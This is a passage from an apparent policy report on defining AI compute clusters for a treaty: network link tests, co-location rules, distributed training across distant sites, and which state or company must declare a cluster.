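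A test that depends on whether a link is working at the moment of inspection would also be awkward. During one large job on cluster A, links between switches failed and recovered several times a minute, and the software rerouted the data. These failures almost never split a large training network because it has so many spare paths, but inspectors shouldn't have to check every hour that it is still connected.

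Routine fault testing may make it easier to get an accurate graph. On OpenAI's networks, a program on every node helps test each link for faults about once every millisecond, even when no job is running. Inspectors could compare the test results with the declared wiring plan. But the operator runs the program and could falsify its output, so inspectors would still need to trace some of the cables themselves.

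### What machines can do and what they are doing

All these answers depend on what the installed equipment could do. MIRI's draft also groups chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", which depends at least partly on how people use them. The phrase might cover only machines that are working together now, or also machines that someone connected for that purpose and then left idle. The second reading is harder to evade by pausing the job, but inspectors would have to show what the owner intended.

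A test based on use can catch machines whose links are too slow to meet any reasonable speed threshold, like the volunteers' three servers in the earlier example. It is also the only kind of test that could separate two customers who share a fast network but never exchange data.

But its results change with the work schedule, even for large groups of machines. Araujo and colleagues describe jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 chips in cluster A, so a threshold of 60,000 might cover the cluster only during the larger job. The word "workloads" is also broad. If each shop in a chain of 20 uses one H100 to analyze camera footage and sends the results to a shared system, the 20 chips arguably perform a workload together, though nobody could train a large model on them that way.

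According to Ansari, cloud providers already record how customers' chips are networked and how much bandwidth they use, mainly for billing and maintenance. Programs trained on such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the records cover one provider at a time and leave out machines that companies run for themselves. No one has systematically tested the programs against an operator trying to disguise a training run, which is the most important case for a treaty.

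The Bureau's guide says that a rating for export control must be easy to complete, open to government audit and independent of software. Installed capacity meets these criteria much better than use does, and it lets a state know its duties before a job starts, so it is probably the better basis for deciding which machines form a covered cluster. A test based on use could then be a second, narrower rule for machines below the link threshold. Their owners would have to declare them before training a model on them together, and the rule would specify training instead of "workloads".

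## Buildings, campuses and cloud regions

A link test groups machines regardless of where they are. But inspectors need an address to visit, and a state has to draw a perimeter on a map, so a treaty also needs a rule about location. The executive order's rule required a cluster's machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". This probably seemed harmless in October 2023, because most large clusters still fitted into one building.

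### Five buildings, one cluster

In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power of one building. They were among the largest in the world, according to Meta (2025). To build a larger one, the company emptied five working data centers at one location and combined them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Engineers had to dig trenches for the fiber between the buildings and quadruple the networking inside them, according to a speaker at a conference covered by the trade site Baxtel. The conversion took a matter of months.

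The cluster's peak capacity is

129,000 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.28 × 10^20 operations per second,

which is above the order's threshold. If the chips are spread evenly, each building has only about 2.6 × 10^19, a quarter of the threshold. So under the order, the meaning of "datacenter" would have decided whether Meta had anything to report.

Meta's own usage doesn't help. In its account of the H100 cluster, five buildings are five data centers. But Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe another group of five Meta buildings, with around 30 megawatts each, as one 150-megawatt "datacenter". It holds 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on one back-end network, or about 16,600 per building. Meta rates a group of 72 such chips at 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, a figure that probably assumes sparsity. Even at that generous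 rate, one building reaches only

16,600 × (360 ÷ 72) × 10^15 = 8.3 × 10^19 operations per second,

while all five reach about 4.2 × 10^20, four times the threshold.

### Three campuses in 2026

The problem is larger at the newest sites. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, combines ordinary data centers, weatherproof tents and buildings rented from the data center companies QTS and Vantage, all spread along the length of a business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that 18 of 27 planned buildings were running by the end of November 2026, with 770,000 H100-equivalents and 676 megawatts for the computing hardware. The estimate assumes that two gas power plants started on schedule. The first six buildings average about 70,000 H100-equivalents, and each tent has about 29,000. Probably no single building reaches the 101,000 equivalent to the order's threshold, but the whole site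 has more than seven times that number.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is only about a third larger, but a test by building would give the opposite result. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight identical buildings totaling 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 127,000 each, so all eight would be above the threshold. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the buildings, and the last two are estimated to open in November. The test would treat the two sites differently because of the size of their buildings, not because of what their owners can train.

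Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes how the company connects the buildings at Prometheus. Each building has its own network, and a layer of large switches above these networks connects them. The connection from a building to this layer typically has between a quarter and a fifth of the capacity inside the building. If every chip has 800 Gbit/s and all of them send data to other buildings at once, each gets about 178 Gbit/s. Two nodes in different buildings could still communicate at full speed if no others were using the network, so a test of the narrowest cut between machines would count the buildings as one cluster.

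Meta calls a group of buildings a region, and it uses the same kind of switches to connect regions to each other. The links between each pair of regions can carry 16 to 48 million Gbit/s. At 16 million Gbit/s, one full set of corrections in the earlier Llama example would cross in less than half a millisecond.

The third case is in and around Memphis. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but much of its electricity comes from gas turbines at a former Duke Energy plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* explains that the project had met opposition in Memphis, while Mississippi gave the turbines temporary approval. Baxtel's directory entry *xAI* lists another of the company's data centers in Southaven, 0.6 kilometers from Colossus 2. The original Colossus is 13 kilometers away. Baxtel calls the Southaven building a cornerstone of a "Greater Memphis" campus,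 so "campus" can be as loosely defined as "datacenter". If the state line were an international border, one government would have to declare most of the chips and another most of the power supply.

### How a cloud region is laid out

The buildings of an AI campus are joined so that they can work as one machine. Cloud companies instead lay out a region so that if one part fails, the rest can keep running.

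Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has 39 regions, according to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*. Each region has at least three "availability zones", and there are 123 zones in all. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and physical security. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, but many kilometers apart so that a flood or power failure is unlikely to hit two of them. Dedicated fiber connects them. AWS's *Availability Zones* puts the delay between zones at less than 10 milliseconds, which is short enough for customers to save each piece of data in two zones at once.

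Nobody would naturally call such a region "a single datacenter". Writing the word "region" into a treaty would also be risky, because it is a commercial term. AWS says other providers often use it to mean one data center. AWS also offers "Local Zones", extensions of a region placed closer to users, and "Outposts", AWS systems in a customer's own building. If duties depended on the region, a company could change its duties by editing its list of locations.

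### Fences, substations, distances and delays

A treaty could define co-location in at least five ways. The narrowest of these is the building, although US export rules on supercomputers are narrower still and count only processors within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. Satellites can see buildings, and operators can't move them quickly. But operators choose how large each building is, and they can house processors in tents instead, as at Prometheus.

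A test based on a shared fence or adjoining land would cover all of Abilene. It also needs a condition about who runs the buildings, as in the definition of a plant site, because neighbors can be competitors. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, is now working with Microsoft on the adjacent 900 megawatts. In New Albany, Epoch AI found AWS and Microsoft sites in the same business park while searching for parts of Meta's Prometheus. Without an operator condition, a land test could merge these companies' sites, but adding one might split Prometheus into several pieces, since Meta's plots don't all touch.

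A treaty could define a facility by its shared power supply, since substations are visible from above and large clusters can't run without them, but operators often divide the supply within a site. Abilene has two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt. At Prometheus, two gas plants each supply a set of six tents, and Meta plans a third plant for six more. A power test could count each set as a separate facility with about 175,000 H100-equivalents, and an operator could make its facilities smaller by building smaller plants.

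The treaty would also have to specify the level at which buildings must share power to be counted together. Every site on a public grid shares power with its neighbors in some sense, but the five buildings that Ardestani and colleagues describe have 60 main switchboards, 12 per building. Shared cooling is an even less useful criterion. Those five buildings have no central liquid cooling, because equipment next to the racks removes the heat, and at Abilene each building has its own row of chillers.

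If the treaty sets a maximum distance between buildings, its drafters have to decide where to measure from and whether buildings can form a chain. Suppose the limit is 10 kilometers and a company has ten small sites in a row, each 9 kilometers from the next. If each site is grouped with the next, all ten become one facility 81 kilometers long. If every pair of sites in a facility has to be within the limit, the row can be divided in several ways, and the operator will prefer the one that gives it the fewest duties.

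A limit on signal delay is in effect a limit on the length of fiber between chips. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip between buildings 100 kilometers of fiber apart takes at least one millisecond. That delay hardly matters for two halls that exchange corrections once per 6.2-second step, but it matters a great deal for chips that share one copy of a model. If those chips had to exchange results 10,000 times in a step, one exchange after another, an extra millisecond each time would add 10 seconds. Engineers can avoid this slowdown by keeping each copy within one building, so a delay limit strict enough to treat buildings as separate clusters would miss clusters that train well across several buildings.

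An operator can also easily make the delay between two machines longer, but can't make it shorter than the distance allows. If a reply arrives within 0.1 milliseconds, the other machine is at most 10 kilometers of fiber away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the machines are far apart, because the operator could have added spare fiber or a software delay.

### How researchers draw the line

Pilz and colleagues counted by campus, partly because counting by building would have missed well-connected chips in neighboring buildings. They ruled out a fixed distance because they didn't know exactly where most of the machines were. Counting by campus was still difficult, and they marked 20 systems as possibly, and 8 more as probably, spread over several campuses.

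A treaty body with addresses and wiring plans would have fewer of these problems than a researcher. Another of their reasons applies better to a treaty. They included machines with poor networks because an owner can replace the network for about 10–20% of the system's total cost. A treaty that ignored every unconnected building on a campus would therefore rely on a barrier that a rich company or government could remove fairly cheaply, and Meta's five buildings suggest that the work can take only months.

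Epoch AI is looser and uses its 10-kilometer limit only as a rule of thumb. Under that rule, the building in Southaven counts as part of Colossus 2, but the original Colossus does not. A loose rule is good enough for Epoch AI because getting such a case wrong has no consequences for the owner. A state deciding whether it has to admit inspectors would want a firmer rule.

### When air-pollution law counts neighbors as one

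American air regulators already have to make this decision for data centers, because of their backup generators and gas turbines. Larger polluters need stricter permits, so it matters whether two neighboring sites count as one "stationary source". Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) sets out the test that the state's Department of Environmental Quality applies. Sites count as one source if they

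- are under common control,
- belong to the same industrial category, and
- stand on properties that touch or are "adjacent".

Neither Virginia nor the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has fixed a distance for "adjacent" that applies to data centers, but Virginia's officials have published their usual practice. Two sites under common ownership generally count as adjacent if they are less than an eighth of a mile (about 200 meters) apart, and generally don't if they are at least a quarter of a mile (about 400 meters) apart. In between, officials decide case by case, using the "common sense notion of a plant", a phrase they trace to a 1980 court decision. They measure between the property boundaries, and may have to decide again if the boundaries or the ownership change.

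The EPA's 2019 guidance interprets "adjacent" by physical proximity alone, according to *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker. Two distant data centers would presumably stay separate sources no matter how much fiber connected them. The firm adds that the same test decides whether a data center and its own power plant count as one source, in which case their combined emissions can exceed a threshold.

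Companies have a strong reason to stay below these thresholds, and officials help them do it. Virginia advises developers not to exceed the major-source limit at any stage of construction. In most of northern Virginia, that limit is 100 tons a year. The EPA now collects the relevant letters and memos in *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. Another law firm's notice, Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), says this material explains how to keep nearby sites under common control from being counted together. Operators would surely ask their lawyers for the same advice about an AI treaty.

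Distance is a sensible test for pollution because fumes from neighboring generators mix in the same air. A rule like Virginia's would work badly for deciding which chips to count together, because an operator could put a quarter mile between two computing halls and add only about two microseconds to each signal, with almost no loss of performance. The rule might work well for deciding how far a site's perimeter extends.

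The middle band would also be awkward in a treaty. In Virginia, a single department decides and can apply common sense. Rival governments are likely to disagree about what common sense requires, so they would probably be better off with one number, even an arbitrary one.

### Six buildings under six tests

Suppose a treaty covers any facility with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one company runs six buildings around a city. Some of the buildings have 400 Gbit/s links to each other, and the others have ordinary 40 Gbit/s connections.

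| Building | H100-equivalents | Location | Substation | 400 Gbit/s links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 110,000 | Main campus | North | None |
| V | 60,000 | Main campus | South | To X |
| W | 30,000 | Main campus | North | None |
| X | 70,000 | 600 meters from the campus | South | To V and Z |
| Y | 50,000 | 8 km from the campus | Its own | None |
| Z | 80,000 | 40 km from the campus | Its own | To X |

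The five co-location tests each give a different total. The last row of the next table adds a test that ignores location and counts links faster than 300 Gbit/s.

| Test | Buildings counted together | Buildings covered | H100-equivalents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | None | U | 110,000 |
| Same fence or adjoining land | U, V and W | U, V, W | 200,000 |
| Shared substation | U with W, V with X | U, V, W, X | 270,000 |
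| Within 10 km of each other | U, V, W, X and Y | U, V, W, X, Y | 320,000 |
| Round-trip delay under 1 millisecond | All six | All six | 400,000 |
| Fast links | V, X and Z | U, V, X, Z | 320,000 |

The distance test and the link test give the same total but count different buildings. The distance test includes W and Y, which can't join the others in a large training run at reasonable speed, and leaves out Z, which can. The substation test correctly groups V with X, but only because they happen to share a power supply. It also groups U with W, which have no fast link between them.

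Small changes to the rule or the layout can change the result. If the delay limit were 0.1 milliseconds and the fiber to Y followed a 12-kilometer route, Y would be excluded even though it is 8 kilometers away. If X stood 150 meters from the campus instead of 600, Virginia's officials would generally treat it as part of the same site, and 270,000 H100-equivalents would count together.

The executive order required both co-location and a fast link. Here it would have covered only U, whether "datacenter" means a building or the campus, because U and V are on the same land but have no fast link, while V and X have a fast link but are on different land. The company would not have had to report its largest machine, the 210,000 H100-equivalents in V, X and Z. The Commerce rule, which had no co-location condition, could have covered it.

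### What the state should declare

Whichever test establishes that a duty exists, the state still has to choose what to declare on the form. It could declare the whole region, each building, or each campus with a list of the clusters inside.

If a treaty counts computing power by region, an operator gains nothing by moving work between buildings, and the treaty body receives fewer forms. If all its regions were large enough to count, AWS would file 39 forms worldwide instead of at least 123. But a combined figure conceals the size of each cluster. Pilz and colleagues ran into this problem with some Chinese computing zones, which publish one combined capacity for several campuses. In the example, 400,000 H100-equivalents could be one cluster or six unconnected ones. A region is also too large to have a perimeter. A circle 100 kilometers across covers almost 8,000 square kilometers, mostly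 homes and offices unrelated to the operator, so inspectors would still need a list of addresses.

Declaring each building gives them that list. They can present themselves at a building's entrance, and its walls don't move when the operator changes the network. Buildings are therefore a good unit for describing a site, but Prometheus shows that they are a bad unit for applying a threshold.

The third option adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach, in which a state must declare a whole site if one plant there meets the criteria. If a cluster identified by the link test is large enough, the state declares every campus that holds part of it, with a map of the buildings and a list of the clusters in them. In the example, U is large enough by itself, and so is the cluster in V, X and Z. The state would file separate declarations for the main campus, X and Z, and all three would list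 the shared cluster under the same reference number. W would appear on the main campus map with its number of chips, and Y would need no declaration.

Epoch AI already keeps records in close to this form, one for each site, with dated entries for the number of buildings in operation and separate entries for the type and number of chips. A treaty would need records that also cover the network, because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, an operator can report selectively unless a verifier knows how a cluster is configured and which devices belong to it. The company in the example could submit accurate records for V and X, omit Z, and understate a training run by more than a third.

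Governments might object that such a file would help saboteurs. Satellite images already show buildings and substations, but fiber routes are much harder to see, and a state might agree to show them only to inspectors on the site. The listing also takes more work than a single total, especially for a cluster with a few thousand chips on each of many campuses.

The treaty still needs a boundary for each campus, and could define a campus as land under one operator, including plots whose boundaries are no more than 400 meters apart. That figure is as arbitrary as Virginia's, but much less depends on it. If X falls just outside the boundary, the state fills in one more form, and the cluster still counts as 210,000 H100-equivalents.

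## One training run across distant sites

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked two very large AI data centers, one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta, so that they could train a single model. They are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A rule that defines a cluster only by its network links might count them as one cluster, even though they are clearly separate campuses.

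In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two situations that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as Microsoft plans to do. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their machines and no central body is in charge. In either case, the developer has two main ways to cope with long or slow links between the machines.

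### Ordinary synchronization over dedicated fiber

A developer can keep averaging corrections after every step, as in ordinary training, and install enough fiber to make the exchange quick. Each site averages its own corrections first, as with the two halls in the earlier Llama calculation, so only one full set has to cross the long link. A site can also start sending while its chips are still calculating.

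NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then repeated the test with the same number of chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, yet training ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. Distance alone therefore seems to be a small obstacle, although the test used only 4% as many chips as the largest job that Araujo and colleagues describe.

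Epoch AI's design study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, describes what the method would need at a far larger scale. The design puts a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A fiber network 4,800 kilometers long would join the sites in a ring. Together they would use 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million chips, which could do a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 4.8 seconds.

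In every step, neighboring sites have to exchange a full set of corrections. At 16 bits per parameter, over links of 6 million Gbit/s, this takes

72 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

The signal's trip around the ring adds about 0.02 seconds, so the whole exchange takes less than 5% of a step. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would last at most five days longer.

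The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers. Even a network ten times as expensive would add only about 5% to the construction cost. These figures are calculations, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would supply so much power. The company would also need permits in many states.

### Synchronizing rarely

The other approach changes the training procedure so that the sites exchange much less data. Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from 2023. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own share of the training data. The sites then average their changes to each parameter.

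Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0, and two sites lower it to 4.6 and 4.8. The changes are 0.4 and 0.2, so the average is 0.3. DiLoCo treats the 0.3 as one large correction and combines it with the corrections from earlier rounds to get a new value, and both sites continue from there. This produces a better model than simply setting the parameter to the average of 4.7.

In the earlier Llama example, a group of chips needs about 1,050 Gbit/s to exchange corrections after each 6.2-second step. If it exchanged them once every 500 steps, or about every 52 minutes, the average rate would fall to roughly 2 Gbit/s.

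The original experiments used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting computation by a third. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site to reach the same quality.

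*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for each other. At each step, a central program collects one of 24 pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, and a site that breaks down doesn't stop the rest. In the paper's tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. That is better than the earlier loss figures would suggest, but the models were small by current standards.

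The method is mainly meant to cope with broken hardware rather than to save bandwidth. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight loosely connected groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continues without the failed chips. So a company might want this method even on a single campus. If it then saved money by buying slower links between its halls, a treaty's link test would count the halls separately even though they train one model.

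### What developers have trained this way

OpenAI split a leading training run between clusters for GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that the computing power the run needed "was not available as part of one cluster". His remark comes from a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* also credits Microsoft "supercomputers", in the plural.

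Google has done the same with several generations of Gemini. It trained the first across more than one data center, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI reports that Google split Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, using ordinary synchronization. Those buildings may have been miles apart. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes a Google region around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with three sites about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away.

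Kryś and colleagues note that neither company has published the exact distances. These runs show that developers of leading models train across several sites, but not that anyone has done so over hundreds of kilometers.

Microsoft has the clearest plan to train one model across distant sites, using two sites that are both called Fairwater. It explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that land and power constraints have made it necessary to spread the work out. Dedicated fiber joins the sites, and Microsoft intends to connect others across the country. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network can join different generations of supercomputers. The announcement named no finished model that Microsoft had trained across both sites, so it is better evidence of intentions than of results. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past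 single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks between regions.

The runs that rarely synchronize are much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 192 gigabits, so each exchange would have taken 38 to 96 seconds with ordinary synchronization. Google's method was more than 20 times faster. The connections were also far slower than the 100 and 300 Gbit/s in the American texts.

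A startup called Prime Intellect went further and trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on different continents connected by the ordinary internet. The contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. More than 800 nodes contributed. INTELLECT-3 was larger still, but the company trained it centrally. Another group, Covenant AI, has trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

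INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models overall. The computation used in internet runs was growing by a factor of 20 per year and that used in leading runs by a factor of 5, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI expects the methods to work at that scale but doubts that the volunteers and startups running them can gather enough chips this decade.

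How much internet training matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. INTELLECT-1's training compute is already within the 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP range that MIRI's draft would monitor. A treaty that covers only runs above 10^26 FLOP could leave out internet training for some years.

### How much location still matters

Critics of site-based definitions can argue that developers have good reasons to spread their chips out and can train one model on distant sites at little extra cost. Each site can then be too small for the treaty to cover, as in the earlier example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Transformer describes a similar worry, that governments will find it harder to track who has enough computing power to train a leading model.

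The claim about cost is well supported for large sites with dedicated fiber. For many small sites on ordinary connections, the evidence comes from much smaller models, and their quality seems to fall as the number of sites grows.

Whether developers will want to spread a run across sites is less clear. Scarce power gives them a reason to, since American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get them. A cluster split across sites has more links that can fail and can't run procedures that need constant communication between sites, while a single campus can run anything designed for a split cluster. Epoch AI thinks companies will use several sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts, far larger than any site today. Meta's latest models fit this prediction.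 *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the company's Muse models to the gigawatt-scale cluster in Ohio. A government that wanted to hide a run would have different reasons for spreading it out.

The weakest part of the argument, at least for commercial developers, is that the sites would be too small to cover. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design uses 300 megawatts and holds about 1,530 of the 51,000 racks. Its share of the total capacity is

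1,530 ÷ 51,000 × 2 × 10^22 = 6 × 10^20 operations per second,

or six times the executive order's threshold. (The total seems to assume 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the site would still be about three times over.) All 23 sites would therefore be covered individually, without any rule about links. The same is true of Microsoft's network, since a single Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

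The argument is much stronger when the sites are small. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that dispersed hardware weakens rules based only on cluster size. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change where the chips can be but not how many a run needs, so anyone who spreads out a large run still has to obtain a great many chips.

A treaty that caps cluster size needs a rule for linked sites much more than one that only requires states to declare large sites. If sites only have to be declared, a company gains nothing by dividing its run between several large sites, because each must be declared anyway. But if the treaty forbids clusters above a certain size, as Aguirre's proposal does at 10^20 operations per second, a company could build two sites of 9 × 10^19, link them, and have a machine nearly twice the legal size.

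### Three ways to treat linked sites

Suppose a treaty covers facilities with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A company trains one model across three sites that are several hundred kilometers apart and connected by fast fiber. Site J has 150,000 H100-equivalents, Site K has 80,000, and Site L, across an international border, has 70,000.

| Treatment | What the treaty body receives | H100-equivalents under facility duties |
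|---|---|---|
| Merge linked sites | One declaration for J, K and L | 300,000 |
| Declare each site and list its links | A declaration for J that names K and L | 150,000 |
| Attach the duty to the run | A declaration of the run that names all three sites | None, unless J is also declared as a site |

Merging the sites gives the true size of the machine, but the resulting facility has no single perimeter, and two governments would have to declare it together.

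If a rule follows chains of links between data centers, the facility it defines could grow without limit. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or 51,200 Gbit/s, which is 170 times the Commerce rule's threshold. If a company laid a single pair between two cities for backups, its data centers there would count as one facility. That would be partly justified, because the pair could carry the corrections in the Llama example in 0.13 seconds. But once Microsoft had joined all its AI sites, the rule would count them as one facility covering much of the United States, and the combined total would be a poor guide to any particular run. The same rule would not group Google's four regions, because their connections were too slow.

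If each site files its own declaration, inspectors have an address and each government answers for its own territory. From J's form, the treaty body would learn that another 150,000 H100-equivalents are within reach of a fast link. K and L would have no duties, but the treaty could set a lower threshold, perhaps 10,000, for sites with a fast link to a declared one. That would still not cover a group of sites that are all below the main threshold. If J closed, nobody would have to declare K or L, although together they have 150,000.

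A duty attached to the training run would close that gap, because it would apply regardless of where the chips are or how slow the links between them are. The executive order's separate rule for models worked this way. Rahman also lists California's SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25.

The difficulty is verifying what developers report. Ansari finds that the United States, the European Union and Britain all rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

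Drafters would also have to say which machines belong to a run. In INTELLECT-2, the nodes that only generated attempts at problems used four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the model. A treaty that counted only the updating nodes would miss 80% of the total. A test based on fast links would also miss the generating nodes, which don't need such links because they can work with a version of the model that is several updates old.

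A treaty could use site declarations and run declarations together. The state would keep a permanent declaration of site J and its links. Before a large run began, the developer would name every site in the run, including K and L. Inspectors at J could then compare the developer's list with the links they find. If the treaty also capped cluster size, the cap would have to apply to the combined capacity of the sites in the run, or the developer could exceed it by adding another site.

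## Who declares when owner, operator and tenant differ

A state files its declarations with the treaty body, but it has to get the figures from companies. A large AI site can involve half a dozen of them. Different companies may own the land, the building and the chips. Another may run the power and cooling, while a cloud customer rents the machines and a developer trains a model on them, though the customer and the developer are often the same firm. If the law doesn't say which company reports, several may report the same cluster, or each may leave it to the others.

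### Six roles at two sites

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, divides these roles among several companies. According to Crusoe (2025), the eight buildings are funded by a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the investment company Blue Owl. The Decoder reports that Crusoe operates the site and Oracle has a 15-year lease on it. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

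Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has a different arrangement. Meta (2025) announced that a joint venture would own the campus, with Blue Owl's funds holding 80% and Meta 20%. Meta manages the property and leases all of it, initially for four years. The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network infrastructure, so Meta presumably buys the chips separately.

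| Role | Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Apparently Lancium, whose name the campus carries | The joint venture |
| Building owner | Apparently the joint venture | The joint venture |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Presumably Meta |
| Building operator | Crusoe | Meta |
| Cloud customer | OpenAI | None |
| Model developer | OpenAI | Meta |

At Abilene, "operator" could mean any of three companies. Crusoe keeps the buildings powered and cooled, Oracle presumably decides which customer gets which machines, and OpenAI decides what to run on them. The most useful definition for a treaty is the firm that assigns the machines and controls the network between them. This cluster operator is probably Oracle at Abilene and Meta at Hyperion.

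### Possession, nationality, control and territory

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the 2023 executive order required anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster to report it. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the chips, Crusoe developed the site, and OpenAI, as the only user, might count as possessing the cluster. If all three had reported the whole site, the Commerce Department would have received reports totaling about 3.06 million H100-equivalents for a site with 1.02 million. Duplicates are a minor problem for a government that only wants information, since officials can compare addresses, but they would be a bigger problem in a treaty that caps a country's total.

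Commerce's 2024 proposal used nationality instead. It applied to a "covered U.S. person", which the Federal Register text defines as

- an American citizen or permanent resident,
- an entity organized under American law, including its foreign branches, or
- any individual located in the United States.

An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster that its branch ran in Norway. If it had set up a Norwegian subsidiary instead, its lawyers could have argued that the subsidiary possessed the cluster and was not organized under American law. There was also a gap at home. A foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would not have been covered, because the clause about location applies only to individuals. (In practice, a foreign company would probably use an American subsidiary, which the rule did cover.)

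The owner's nationality works badly as a treaty's main rule for deciding which state declares a cluster. Japan would have to declare a Japanese company's cluster in France, although Japanese officials have no right to enter French buildings. If the owner came from a state outside the treaty, nobody would have to declare the cluster.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemical parks by operational control. Applied to AI clusters, this test would make the cluster operator the one who declares, and the operator knows how many chips there are and how they connect. But a treaty binds governments, and operational control doesn't settle which government is responsible.

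In most cases, a cluster's location settles which state declares it, because a government can send officials into a building on its own soil and punish a company there that refuses to report. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state is responsible for the clusters "within their jurisdiction". That phrase is a little ambiguous, because another article of the draft refers to "borders and jurisdictions", as if the two were different, and states often claim jurisdiction over their own companies abroad. Two governments could then be responsible for one cluster. A final text should say that the chips' location takes priority.

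The simplest combination is to make the state where a cluster is located and the firm that operates it responsible for declaring it. The owner's nationality can still serve as a check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the company that owns them, but they caution that the owner's name may not reveal where the chips are. Each state could require its companies to list the chips they own abroad, and the treaty body could compare these lists with the host countries' declarations.

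### Whether a shared owner should join clusters

Suppose a treaty covers clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cloud company has 120,000 H100s in one hall, all on one fast network, and rents 40,000 to each of three unrelated customers. Nothing has to be declared if chips are counted by customer, but if they are counted by network, the hall holds a cluster of 120,000, which is over the threshold.

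Counting by network is safer, because the company can give the whole hall to one customer when the leases end. A large cluster can change users quickly, without anyone having to build a new machine. xAI built Colossus in Memphis, and its chips now belong to SpaceX's AI division, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents.

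The three customers might reasonably object that inspectors are coming only because of their neighbors. To address this, the treaty can make the cloud company responsible for the declaration, which can show that no customer has more than 40,000 chips. Inspectors could then count the hardware without asking what each customer is doing.

The result changes if the customers own their machines and rent only space, power and cooling. If each customer has its own network, with no fast link to the others, the hall contains three clusters of 40,000. The landlord can't combine them, so a shared landlord is no reason to count them together.

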